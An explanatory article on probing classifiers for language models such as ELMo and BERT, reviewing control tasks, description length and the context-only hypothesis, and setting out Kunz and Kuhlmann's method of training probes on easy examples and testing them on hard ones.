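# Testing probes of language models by training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

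## Probing classifiers and what a high score leaves open

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier trained to read a property of a text from the numbers inside a language model. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or concern content, such as whether a statement is true. When a probe gives right answers on texts outside its training data, researchers have often concluded that the model encodes the property. This conclusion can be wrong, because a probe can also score well by using cues that merely accompany the property in the data. Training the probe on easy examples and testing it on hard ones can reveal this problem, since a cue that works only in the easy cases should fail in the hard ones. The idea came out of several years of argument over what probing accuracies mean, mostly for grammatical properties.

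### From a sentence to an accuracy

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer below and computes new ones, mixing in information from other words in the text. A word's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer. At the bottom layer, layer 0, the vectors do not yet depend on the neighbouring words.

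Most of the early arguments concern two models from 2018, ELMo and BERT, both tiny by present standards. ELMo processes a sentence in both directions and has two layers above its word vectors. Google's BERT has twelve layers in its base version and was trained mainly to predict words hidden in its input.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran an experiment that has all the usual steps. They took the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which annotators have given every word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The training portion has 39,832 sentences, or about 950,000 words. They fed the sentences to ELMo and kept the first-layer vector of each word, leaving ELMo's own weights frozen. On these vectors they trained a linear probe, which computes

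$$\text{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $h$ is the word's vector, $A$ is a matrix with one row per tag and $b$ holds one offset per tag. The result is a probability for each of the 45 tags. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the annotators' tags get high probabilities. Then came sentences that the probe had not trained on. For each word the probe received the vector alone, without the sentence, and its most probable tag counted as its answer. It matched the annotators on 97.2% of the words.

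This task is called part-of-speech tagging, and it is one of two that matter for what follows. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) illustrates it with the sentence "The Met is closing soon". Here "Met" is a noun, the name of a museum, and a reader can tell it from the past tense of "meet" only by the words around it. If a probe tags "Met" correctly from the word's vector, that vector must contain some information about the surrounding words.

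The other task, dependency labelling, concerns pairs of words. In a dependency analysis, every word but one depends on another word, called its head, and the link between the two (a dependency arc) is labelled with a grammatical relation. For example, in "I am not sure how reliable that is, though", a sentence from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), "I" depends on "sure" and the label is "nominal subject". The probe gets the two words' vectors and has to pick the label. Some experiments use a related task, edge prediction, in which the probe has to find the arc itself.

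### Decoding a property or learning the task

Probing of this kind became very common. *Holmes: A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, counted 274 studies of language models' linguistic abilities up to August 2023, and about three quarters of them used classifiers. Agreement on what the scores mean did not keep pace. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), found that researchers took a high score as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these words. They took a low score to mean that the property was absent or unusable.

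A high score is hard to interpret because the probe itself learns, and in the experiment above it had some 950,000 labelled examples to learn from. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves everything in the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. By that reasoning, such a probe could do as well with the bare sentence as with anything ELMo computes. The 97.2% score could therefore mean that ELMo's vectors already encode parts of speech in a form the probe can readily use. But the vectors may instead contain only raw material, such as the word's identity and traces of its neighbours, from which the probe has learned to tag parts of speech itself.

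Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, distinguishes this worry from another, that the vectors encode the property but the model doesn't use it. Testing for that requires changing the representation and observing the model's output.

### Simple probes and random networks

The oldest remedy is to keep the probe simple, usually linear, so that it can work out little on its own. Hewitt and Liang found support for this when they compared their linear probe with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with a hidden layer. The MLP scored 97.3%, almost the same as the linear probe. But it often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Dataproducts" or the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP was detecting signs of plurality and signs of being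 a name separately, then combining them into its own rule.

However, a linear probe may miss some of what ELMo encodes about sentence structure. On edge prediction, its counterpart reached 89.0%, while the MLP reached 92.3%. And although a linear probe cannot carry out an elaborate computation, it can still use a linearly available cue that has little to do with grammar.

Another remedy is to replace the trained weights with random numbers, train the same probe on the resulting vectors, and credit the model's training only with the difference between the two scores. That difference can be small. With an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly, against 97.2% for ELMo's first layer and 96.6% for its second. The gap was wider for edge prediction, at 79.9% against 89.7% for the first layer. If the trained model scores clearly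 higher, the architecture and word vectors alone can't explain its score. But the comparison doesn't show what the trained network has added, which could be syntax or a better record of the surrounding words.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's own proposal was to measure directly how much a probe can memorise. A control task keeps the inputs and the set of possible answers but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. For every distinct word in the vocabulary they drew a tag at random, and every occurrence of the word then carried that tag whatever the sentence. ("Cat" might be a preposition throughout.) For edge prediction each word drew one of three behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Since the assignment is random, they argued, the representation cannot have encoded it, and any success must come from the probe memorising which word goes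 with which answer. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points, and the MLP scored 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP could thus learn far more by rote, though the two probes were about equally accurate on real tags. On edge prediction, the MLP scored slightly higher on the random behaviours (93.0%) than on the real arcs. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity in tagging to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy.

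Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer tag 0.6 points more accurately than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes are more selective, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes rely on it there.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that a control task always labels "love" a noun or always labels it a verb, so the best possible solution is simply to memorise the labels. They thought this too trivial and too unlike language to be a good yardstick. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through a prompt to the model, with no classifier on top, reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but the study's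 other tests pointed the opposite way. This casts doubt on the premise that success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

The method is still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will succeed when patched into the model. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by 0.284 and 0.263 on average in AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Position alone therefore cannot explain the real probes' scores. But a control task rules out only the cues its designer thought of, and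 Belinkov remarks that for properties of whole sentences, it is less clear what the random labels should be attached to.

### Description length

Voita and Titov changed the measure instead of the labels. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If she knows of no regularity in the data, she needs $\log_2 K$ bits for each label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. She needs far fewer if she has a probe that predicts the labels well, but Bob then needs the probe too, so the bits required to convey it are added to the total.

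One of their two ways of counting that cost, the online code, never sends the probe at all. Alice sends a first small block of $m$ labels at full price. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on through $S$ blocks until the data run out:

$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \, \sum_{k \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_k \mid x_k)}.$$

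Here $B_j$ is the $j$-th block, $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the vector and the label of example $k$, and $q_j$ is the probability that the probe gives to that label after training on all the blocks before $B_j$. The total code length is shorter if the probe predicts labels well after training on only a few blocks. The other method, the variational code, explicitly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and prunes unneeded units.

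On Hewitt and Liang's tagging data, using the MLP with two hidden layers, description length distinguished the real task from the control task where accuracy did not. At ELMo's layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%), yet the online code needed 302 kilobits for the control labels and 173 for the real ones. At the first layer it needed 515 and 96, compared with about 5,100 for sending the labels uncompressed. Pruning the two hidden layers, of 1,000 units each, left 55 and 35 units for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings at layer 0, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight and description length in none. Description length also helps distinguish trained networks from random ones. In dependency labelling, a probe on ELMo's first layer reached 94.0% accuracy and needed 74 kilobits in the online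 code, compared with 90.3% and 106 kilobits for a randomised ELMo.

A short code therefore shows that some strong regularity links the vectors to the labels, and it rules out that the probe reached its score by memorisation or with a very complicated rule. But a shortcut feature, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training examples but not in general, can also be a strong regularity that is easy to learn.

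### The neighbouring-word experiment

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested how much information a word's vector holds about the words around it. They trained a separate probe to name the word at each position from three places before to three places after, including the word itself. Each probe had a single hidden layer of 64 units and chose among 8,282 different words. The 43,124 training examples came from the English Web Treebank, and the results are averages over five runs.

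Probes on BERT's layer 0 identified neighbouring words correctly in only 6% to 12% of cases. Accuracy rose steeply in higher layers, peaking at 62.3% for the next word (layer 3) and 51.2% for the previous word (layer 2). For words two places away it peaked at 24.2% (layer 6), and for words three places away at 14.7%, also around the middle layers. Accuracy fell again after these peaks. Probes on ELMo's first layer could also identify neighbouring words, but somewhat less accurately.

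| Accuracy (%) in naming | BERT, best layer | ELMo, word vectors | ELMo, layer 1 | ELMo, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word itself | 84.8 | 85.0 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| the next word | 62.3 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 33.7 |
| the previous word | 51.2 | 11.3 | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| words two places away | 24.2 | 7.6 | 21.5 | 15.9 |
| words three places away | 14.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 10.1 |

These figures are high for a choice among 8,282 words, and Kunz and Kuhlmann consider them conservative. A probe that misses the exact neighbour may still recover a similar word, such as another form of the same verb, which would be almost as useful for many tasks.

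The result weakens a common argument for probing. Researchers had reasoned that a probe that receives one word's vector at a time cannot work out relations between words, so if it succeeds at a syntactic task, the syntax must already be in the vector. But if the vector also carries a compressed copy of the neighbouring words, the probe receives information about a fair part of the sentence and may be able to work out those relations itself.

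### The context-only hypothesis

Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed the context-only hypothesis, which a probing study should have to reject, much like a null hypothesis in statistics. It holds that the probe learns its task solely from information about which words stand next to the word in question. A probe might learn tagging this way, since Waldis and colleagues note that the tag of a word like "man" depends mostly on its surroundings, such as a preceding "the".

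Kunz and Kuhlmann then went through the existing baselines and argued that none can reject the hypothesis:

- Random word vectors, one for each distinct word, test only whether the probe can memorise. They contain no neighbours.
- Control tasks have the same weakness, since knowing the neighbours is no help with random labels.
- Word vectors from layer 0 lack the context that the hypothesis says is doing the work, so beating them is just what it predicts.
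- Random networks do mix in context and make a stronger baseline. But the trained model may compress the context better, or record a different part of it, and nobody can treat the random network as the trained one minus syntax.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, says that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But a probe can be highly selective even when the representation does not encode parts of speech as such. If the probe worked them out from neighbouring words, it would still do well on the real tags and badly on the random tags of a control task.

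Restricting the probe doesn't solve the problem either, they argue, because there is no theory of how small a probe or a training set must be before learning the task becomes impossible. They also tried it on about 5,000 dependency arcs, comparing BERT's layer 6, the best layer for these tasks, with layer 0 while cutting the hidden units from 64 to 1 and the training examples from 4,096 to 64. If layer 6 encoded the relations in a ready form, its advantage should have grown as the probe got weaker, but it shrank. Layer 0 was ahead with up to 1,024 examples for dependency labels and up to 512 for edge prediction. A brief look at the errors suggested that probes on layer 0 learned the simplest relations faster, such as the one between a noun and its article, probably because a word like "the" is easier to recognise there.

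This result may be compatible with Voita and Titov's, even though their online code also rewards learning from few examples and clearly favours the contextual layers. Their dependency data, from the same treebank, had about 204,000 training examples, so the range where layer 0 led in Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiment would cover only roughly the first 0.5% of the data transmitted. The models and probes also differed. Still, Kunz and Kuhlmann's result shows that a verdict about "easy" learning can depend heavily on which part of the learning curve one examines.

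The hypothesis also offers another explanation for a well-known finding. Several studies had reported that probes predict parts of speech best from lower layers and relations across the sentence best from middle layers, an order that resembles the stages of a traditional language-processing pipeline. Kunz and Kuhlmann observed that a word's immediate neighbours are easiest to recover from the lower layers and more distant words from the middle ones. The same pattern could therefore arise if each task did best in the layers where the words it needs are easiest to recover.

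They showed that a probe might be relying on neighbouring words alone, and that the usual checks do not rule this out. They did not show or claim that any probe actually does so. Their own results give some reason to doubt it as a full explanation, since the record of words three places away is faint and many dependency arcs are longer than that. They advised reading probing results as evidence of how helpful the features in a representation are for learning a task.

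### Training and test data from the same source

All these remedies change the probe, the representation, the labels or the scoring, but not how the test examples relate to the training examples. Hewitt and Liang used the treebank's standard split, as did Voita and Titov. Waldis and colleagues probed 59 models and checked their probes by compression and, for the smaller models, by selectivity. When a dataset had no split of its own, they divided it 70/10/20 into training, development and test sets. In each case the test examples come from at least roughly the same distribution as the training examples.

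Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 probing datasets for overlap, meaning test items that a classifier could get right by looking them up in the training data. By their count, lookup was enough for 89.73% of the part-of-speech items in the English Web Treebank and for 37.98% of the dependency labels. When they removed such items from the tests, accuracy fell for both trained and random networks, but in 11 of the 17 datasets it fell further for the random ones. In one of these 11, which involves dividing sentences into phrases, a linear probe lost 12% of its accuracy on BERT and 25% on a randomised BERT. Removing the items thus revealed a difference between trained and random networks that the full test set had partly hidden, without requiring a special probe or a measure other than accuracy.

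Removing repeated items leaves other cues in place. When the data are split at random, a cue that predicts the label in the training portion predicts it about equally well in the test portion. For example, if a preceding "the" is a good sign of a noun in the training sentences, it is also a good sign in the test sentences, and a probe that relies on it scores as well as one that has learned something more general.

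## Why a probe should be tested on harder examples than it was trained on

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, proposed to break this match between training and test data on purpose. The better a probe trained on easy examples does on hard ones, they argue, the more evidence there is that it uses abstract linguistic knowledge in the word vectors. They make the case in a few sentences and leave part of it implicit. Spelled out, it has four steps:

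1. Classifiers, and neural networks in particular, do well mainly within the range of their training data.
2. After a random split, a shortcut feature works as well in the test set as in the training set, so the test score cannot expose it.
3. Among harder examples the shortcut and the label come apart, while the property keeps its relation to the label.
4. So if a probe trains on easy examples and still succeeds on hard ones, it has probably found a generalisable feature, meaning one whose relation to the label stays the same from easy examples to hard ones.

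Suppose three quarters of a dataset's examples are easy, and some cue gives the right label for 95% of the easy examples but only 50% of the hard ones. A probe that uses only this cue scores about 84% on a random test set. A second probe uses a feature that is right 84% of the time on both easy and hard examples, so it also scores 84%. On the hard examples alone, the first probe scores 50% and the second still scores 84%.

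This example depends only on premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 adds a different reason to expect failure, since a probe that uses no shortcut may still go wrong on hard examples because they are unlike its training data. Success is therefore more impressive, but failure is harder to interpret because it could have either cause.

### Failures outside the training range

Much of the evidence for premise 1 comes from tasks that don't involve language. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Hill and colleagues generated puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the network has to pick it from eight candidates, so guessing is right 12.5% of the time. The pictures follow rules, such as the shapes getting darker along each row.

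Colour and size each had ten ordered values, so the test puzzles could differ from the training puzzles in controlled ways. In one version, the training puzzles used every other value and the test puzzles used the values in between. In another, the training puzzles used the lower half of the values and the test puzzles used the upper half. The kinds of rules stayed the same. The best network, a Wild Relation Network (WReN) that compares pictures in pairs, trained on 1.2 million puzzles per version.

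| Colours and sizes in the test puzzles | Accuracy on held-out puzzles like those in training (%) | Accuracy on test puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| same values as in training | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| values between the training values | 79.0 | 64.4 |
| values above the training values | 69.3 | 17.2 |

The versions differ in difficulty, so the useful comparison is within each row. In the last row, WReN's score fell from 69.3% to only slightly above the 14.1% scored by a network that received the eight candidates without the grid, so the grid hardly helped WReN. Also training WReN to name the rules behind each puzzle raised the 69.3% to 93.6%, but the score on the test puzzles slipped to 15.5%. Barrett and colleagues suspected that the network might not properly perceive shades and sizes it hadn't seen in training. If so, it could have learned the rules and still been unable to apply them.

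*Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues, 2019) varied length instead. The input was a string of three binary digits followed by the names of lookup tables, drawn from a set of six. Each table turned one such string into another, and the network had to apply the tables in order and write down every intermediate result. The training set had about 10,000 examples that chained one to four tables, and the hardest tests chained up to nine. The strongest existing model in the comparison, a small recurrent network with a transformer's attention mechanism, got every test sequence of familiar length right, but none when the input was three tokens longer than in training.

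Dubois and colleagues' own attention mechanism did better. The results it wrote down on this task were correct, but it often stopped too soon. They concluded that the network probably counted its steps and became more likely to stop once the count passed any it had met in training. This rule is a shortcut feature that causes no errors on sequences of the lengths used in training, so only longer sequences reveal it.

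Kunz and Kuhlmann describe both experiments slightly inaccurately. They cite Barrett and colleagues for the weakness of ResNets, a common type of image network, but the only ResNet in the extrapolation test was the one without the grid. They cite Dubois and colleagues as evidence that transformers cannot handle longer sequences, but the network was recurrent and had only its attention in common with the transformer. Dubois and colleagues left models built entirely on attention for later work. Kunz and Kuhlmann also cite a finding about a model closer to BERT. RoBERTa, a 2019 model of the same kind, can compare people's ages only within a restricted range.

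In more recent work on how language models handle a change of format, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models of up to 8 billion parameters on planning problems, which ask how quickly a task can finish if some of its steps run in parallel. Models trained on problems written as graphs or code did well on new problems in the same form, but did not reliably improve on the same kind of problem in everyday language. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 78.2% of the language problems when trained first on graphs and then on language, 69.8% after equally long training on language alone, and 43.1% when trained first on language and then on graphs. The problems did not get longer or harder, so these results support premise 1 only in the broad sense that training in one region of the data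 often fails to carry over to another, although it can.

The abilities of transformers matter less for probing than they may seem to, because only the probe has to extrapolate. BERT's own training included long and complicated sentences, and its weights stay frozen while the probe is trained and tested. The probe has been trained only on easy examples, and in that respect it is more like the small, single-purpose networks of 2018 and 2019 than a current language model.

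Unlike those networks, which had to process the unfamiliar inputs themselves, a probe receives vectors that BERT has already computed. If BERT marks the subject of a verb in the same way whether the two words are adjacent or ten words apart, the vectors from the harder sentence will resemble the probe's training vectors in the features that identify the subject. The test is meant to detect this consistency.

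### What random splits conceal

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, measured how far random splits overstate performance. Two of their seven tasks were probing tasks on BERT's sentence vectors, with logistic regression as the probe. One was a word classification task, and the other was to detect whether two neighbouring words had changed places. They compared a random split with a split that put the longest 10% or so of the sentences in the test set, and with new sentences from a different collection of books. Their measure was error reduction,

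$$r = \frac{p_s - p_b}{1 - p_b},$$

where $p_s$ is the system's score and $p_b$ that of a random baseline. A value of 0 means no better than the baseline, and 1 means no errors.

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences as test set | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| word classification (BERT probe) | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.279 |
| swapped words (BERT probe) | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.450 |
| part-of-speech tagging (trained tagger) | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.927 |

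On both probing tasks, the random split greatly overestimated performance on new books, and the split by length gave a closer estimate. This fits premise 2, since a random split keeps in the test set any peculiarity of the original collection that the probe has picked up. The result doesn't show that the peculiarities were shortcuts, because the new books may have differed in many ways and nobody had selected them for being harder.

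Longer sentences are not necessarily harder in a way that matters for the task. Testing the tagger on the longest sentences changed its score by only 0.002, although its score on new text was clearly lower. In five of the seven tasks, the split by length still gave a better result than the new sample did.

### Three meanings of interpolation

Premise 1 refers to the range of the training data. Researchers call generalization within this range interpolation and generalization beyond it extrapolation, but they use these terms in three senses, and the premise is more plausible in some senses than in others.

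Kunz and Kuhlmann use "interpolation" to mean prediction on inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. A random split draws the training and test inputs from the same distribution, so it tests interpolation whatever the individual test examples look like.

Barrett and colleagues use "interpolation" differently, to mean that the test values of a chosen variable fall between the training values. Their interpolation puzzles come from outside the training distribution, because in training the rules never produce any of the colours and sizes that they produce in the test puzzles. *Slot Abstractors* (2024), a later study of abstract visual reasoning that uses the same puzzles, accordingly lists "interpolation" among its out-of-distribution tests. The distinction matters because WReN lost 14.6 points on the in-between values but less than one point on puzzles from the training distribution.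 Conversely, a test example can be inside the training distribution but outside the training range, as when a random test set contains a sentence longer than any in the training set.

Dubois and colleagues extend the idea of a range from one variable to all of them. The lowest and highest training values of each coordinate define a box, and a test point counts as extrapolation if at least one of its coordinates falls outside that coordinate's training range.

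In the stricter, geometric sense, interpolation means prediction inside the convex hull of the training points. The hull consists of every weighted average of the points, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adopts this definition and concludes that when the data have many dimensions, generalising requires extrapolation even if the training and test data come from the same distribution.

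### The convex hull in 768 dimensions

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) turned this consequence into a general objection in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. If nearly every new point lies outside the hull and classifiers still do well, then whether a point lies inside it does little to predict how well a classifier will generalise.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero et al., 2021) takes its main theorem from *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988). As the later paper states it, the theorem concerns points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the convex hull of $N$ training points if $N$ is below $2^{d/2}/d$, and almost certainly inside if $N$ is above it. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, which would put this threshold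 at about $5 \times 10^{112}$ training points. Hewitt and Liang's training set, which was unusually large for a probe, had only about 950,000 words.

The second half of that statement cannot be right, as a short calculation shows. Let the ball have radius 1 and let the new point $x$ lie at distance $r$ from the centre. A flat cut through $x$, at right angles to the line from the centre, slices off a cap. If the cap contains no training point, $x$ is outside the hull. The cap fits into a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so it takes up at most a fraction $(1-r^2)^{d/2}$ of the volume, and therefore

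$$P(x \text{ inside the hull}) \le N\,(1-r^2)^{d/2}.$$

In 768 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies next to its surface, and more than half of all points have a distance $r$ from the centre above 0.999. With $5 \times 10^{112}$ training points, the bound on the probability that a typical point falls inside their hull is below $10^{-900}$. The threshold is actually the sample size needed before even one of the sample's own points falls inside the hull of the others. The sample must be vastly larger still for a typical new point to fall inside. So the mistake, if anything, makes Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion too weak.

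Real vectors do not fill a ball evenly, and they may not use all 768 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues show that the dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. But even their threshold exceeds 950,000 points once this dimension reaches 52. Many probes train on far less data, and the smallest training sets in Kunz and Kuhlmann's 2020 experiments had 64 examples. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that if there are fewer training points than dimensions, the hull is flat and a new point almost never lies in it.

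Balestriero and colleagues also checked the 512-coordinate vectors of a trained image network, a ResNet. They picked 10, 20 or 30 coordinates at random and measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. With a million training images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, the share was 90% for 10 coordinates, 26% for 20 and 1% for 30.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but thinks it is applied to the wrong space. Data described by many coordinates may vary in only a few ways, and so lie on a curved surface with few dimensions. For example, a point halfway along an arc is between the arc's ends when measured along the arc, but it isn't on the straight line that joins them. He compressed the 128 coordinates in the last hidden layer of several image networks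 and found that 4 to 8 numbers were enough to keep their accuracy. In this compressed space most test images fell inside the hull, but their distance to nearby training images predicted accuracy better than whether they were inside it. His networks were small and worked on handwritten digits and tiny photos, so it is unclear whether a language model's vectors can be compressed as far.

The objection does defeat one version of premise 1, which places the random test words inside the hull of the training words, where the probe is reliable, and the hard words outside it. In the full space of BERT's vectors, practically all the words of both kinds are outside the hull. Classifiers must also be able to work outside the hull, since Hewitt and Liang's probe tagged nearly all new words correctly from vectors with hundreds of coordinates.

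The other definitions of interpolation still work. If interpolation means testing on points from the same distribution, a random test set remains an interpolation test even if every point in it lies outside the hull. A range on a chosen variable, such as sentence length, has only one dimension, so the hull is just the interval from the shortest training sentence to the longest. The box that Dubois and colleagues use also works well. With $n$ training points from the same distribution, the chance that a new point sets a new maximum or minimum on a given coordinate is at most $2/(n+1)$, so its chance of falling outside the box over $d$ coordinates is at most $2d/(n+1)$. For 768 coordinates and the 43,124 training words of Kunz and Kuhlmann's neighbouring-word experiment, this bound is under 4%.

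The argument for harder tests should rest on a deliberate change in the data that the researcher can describe. The claim that ordinary test examples lie geometrically inside the training data does not strengthen this argument.

### Beyond the training data with a ReLU network or a linear probe

How a probe handles unfamiliar vectors depends partly on its form. Kunz and Kuhlmann's probe has one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units can closely approximate a curve by joining many straight pieces.

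In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how neural networks predict outside the region from which training points can come. The high-dimensional objection does not apply to their results, because a new point from the same distribution is inside this region even if it lies outside the hull of a particular sample.

They prove that along any straight line out from the origin, the network's output soon becomes a straight line too. If $v$ is the direction and $f$ the network, then for large $t$

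$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \approx \beta_v h,$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ is constant for that direction and the error in the slope shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer that are infinitely wide and learn in infinitely small steps by minimising squared error. Experiments with ordinary networks of various widths and depths showed the same behaviour, often starting right at the edge of the training data. A network that has learned a quadratic function or a wave inside the training region therefore goes wrong outside it, because it continues with a straight line.

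When the true function is linear, a network that continues in a straight line beyond its training data may be correct. Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the network learns a linear function everywhere if the training region extends in every direction from the origin. When they held one coordinate fixed in training, or allowed it only positive values, the network extrapolated badly. They connect this to shortcuts, using the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Combinations such as a camel on grass are missing, so the training data leave some directions uncovered and the theorem no longer applies.

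The result about directions is probably more relevant to BERT, which rescales each vector at the end of every layer and so keeps the vectors' lengths fairly similar. Hard examples are therefore unlikely to lie much further out along the same lines as the easy ones, but they may well combine features in ways that the easy ones do not. Neither theorem strictly applies to a probe with 64 hidden units that learns to choose among labels, so the theorems are only a guide to what can go wrong.

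A linear probe's scores follow the same linear formula everywhere, so it has no curve that could straighten out at the edge of the training data and cause errors. But its weights can still be wrong. Xu and colleagues note that the training data determine a linear function uniquely only if they have full rank, meaning no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. In easy examples, a shortcut may match the property perfectly, and then many different sets of weights fit equally well.

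Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the vector has two coordinates. One carries the property and equals $y$. The other carries a shortcut and equals $2y$ in every easy example. If training starts from zero weights and proceeds by gradient descent, every update is proportional to $(1, 2)$, so the final weights are too. Up to a constant factor, an easy example with label +1 gets the score $1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2 = 5$, which is safely positive. Now take a hard example with the same label in which the shortcut points the other way:

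$$1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot (-2) = -3.$$

The probe gives the wrong label, although the vector contains the property in perfectly linear form. If the shortcut coordinate had been zero, the score would have been +1 and the label correct. A linear probe can therefore give a shortcut a lot of weight and still pass the test, if the shortcut is merely absent from the hard examples. It can also fail when the representation does contain the property, which is one reason Kunz and Kuhlmann do not treat failure as proof that the property is missing.

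### Whether hard examples break the shortcut

Premise 3 is the one that a researcher has to establish separately for each task, because a shortcut may still work on harder examples. For dependency labelling, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) worried most that probes could use information about neighbouring words as a shortcut. Their probes recovered adjacent words from BERT's vectors far more often than words three places away, so this shortcut should help much less when a word is far from its head. The relation itself does not change with distance, since a noun can be the subject of a verb however many words separate them.

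Testing on longer sentences does not rule out a shortcut based on neighbouring words. A noun in a forty-word sentence often has the same immediate neighbours as a noun in a ten-word sentence, so a probe that tags words by looking for a preceding "the" can still succeed. Premise 3 can also fail if the hard examples include rare constructions on which even the annotators disagree. The relation between the property and the label then becomes less reliable too, and a probe that uses the right feature will lose accuracy along with one that does not.

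## Building the test, with length and distance as hardness

Kunz and Kuhlmann built their test from an ordinary probing dataset. They drew 1,000 sentences at random from the training section of the English Web Treebank and another 1,000 from its development section for testing. Preliminary runs on the whole treebank showed the same trends, so the smaller samples mainly saved computing time. They passed every sentence through the base version of BERT and kept each word's vector at all 13 layers, counting layer 0. When BERT split a word into several pieces, they kept the vector of the last piece.

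Every experiment uses the same probe architecture, with 64 ReLU units. The two tasks are part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling. In dependency labelling, the probe is given the correct arc and only has to pick its label.

Kunz and Kuhlmann trained each probe for five epochs (passes through the training data), in batches of 64 examples. They repeated every run with 10 random seeds and averaged the best accuracy from any epoch of each run. They mention no separate data for choosing the epoch, so they probably used the test score itself, which would raise all the scores slightly. This may raise the extrapolation scores most, because a probe that gets worse on hard examples as it adapts to the easy ones is still scored at its best epoch.

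### Easy examples, hard examples and a discarded middle

The procedure needs a hardness score, a function $m$ that gives every example $e$ a number. If $m(e) > m(e')$, then $e$ counts as harder than $e'$. Two cut-offs, $m_1$ and $m_2$, then define an easy set and a hard set:

$$D_{\text{easy}} = \{e \mid m(e) < m_1\}, \qquad D_{\text{hard}} = \{e \mid m(e) > m_2\}.$$

Examples with scores from $m_1$ to $m_2$ belong to neither set. Without this gap, the hardest training examples would be almost as hard as the easiest test examples, and a probe could get many test examples right without extrapolating far. A wider gap makes the test stricter but leaves fewer examples to train or test on.

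For most of their scores, Kunz and Kuhlmann set $m_1$ at the median and $m_2$ at the 75th percentile. Since both inequalities are strict, at most half of the examples are easy and at most a quarter are hard.

### Why the test needs a control setup

They compare three setups, which differ only in the examples used for training and testing:

| Setup | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
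| standard | all | all |
| control | all | hard only |
| extrapolation | easy only | hard only |

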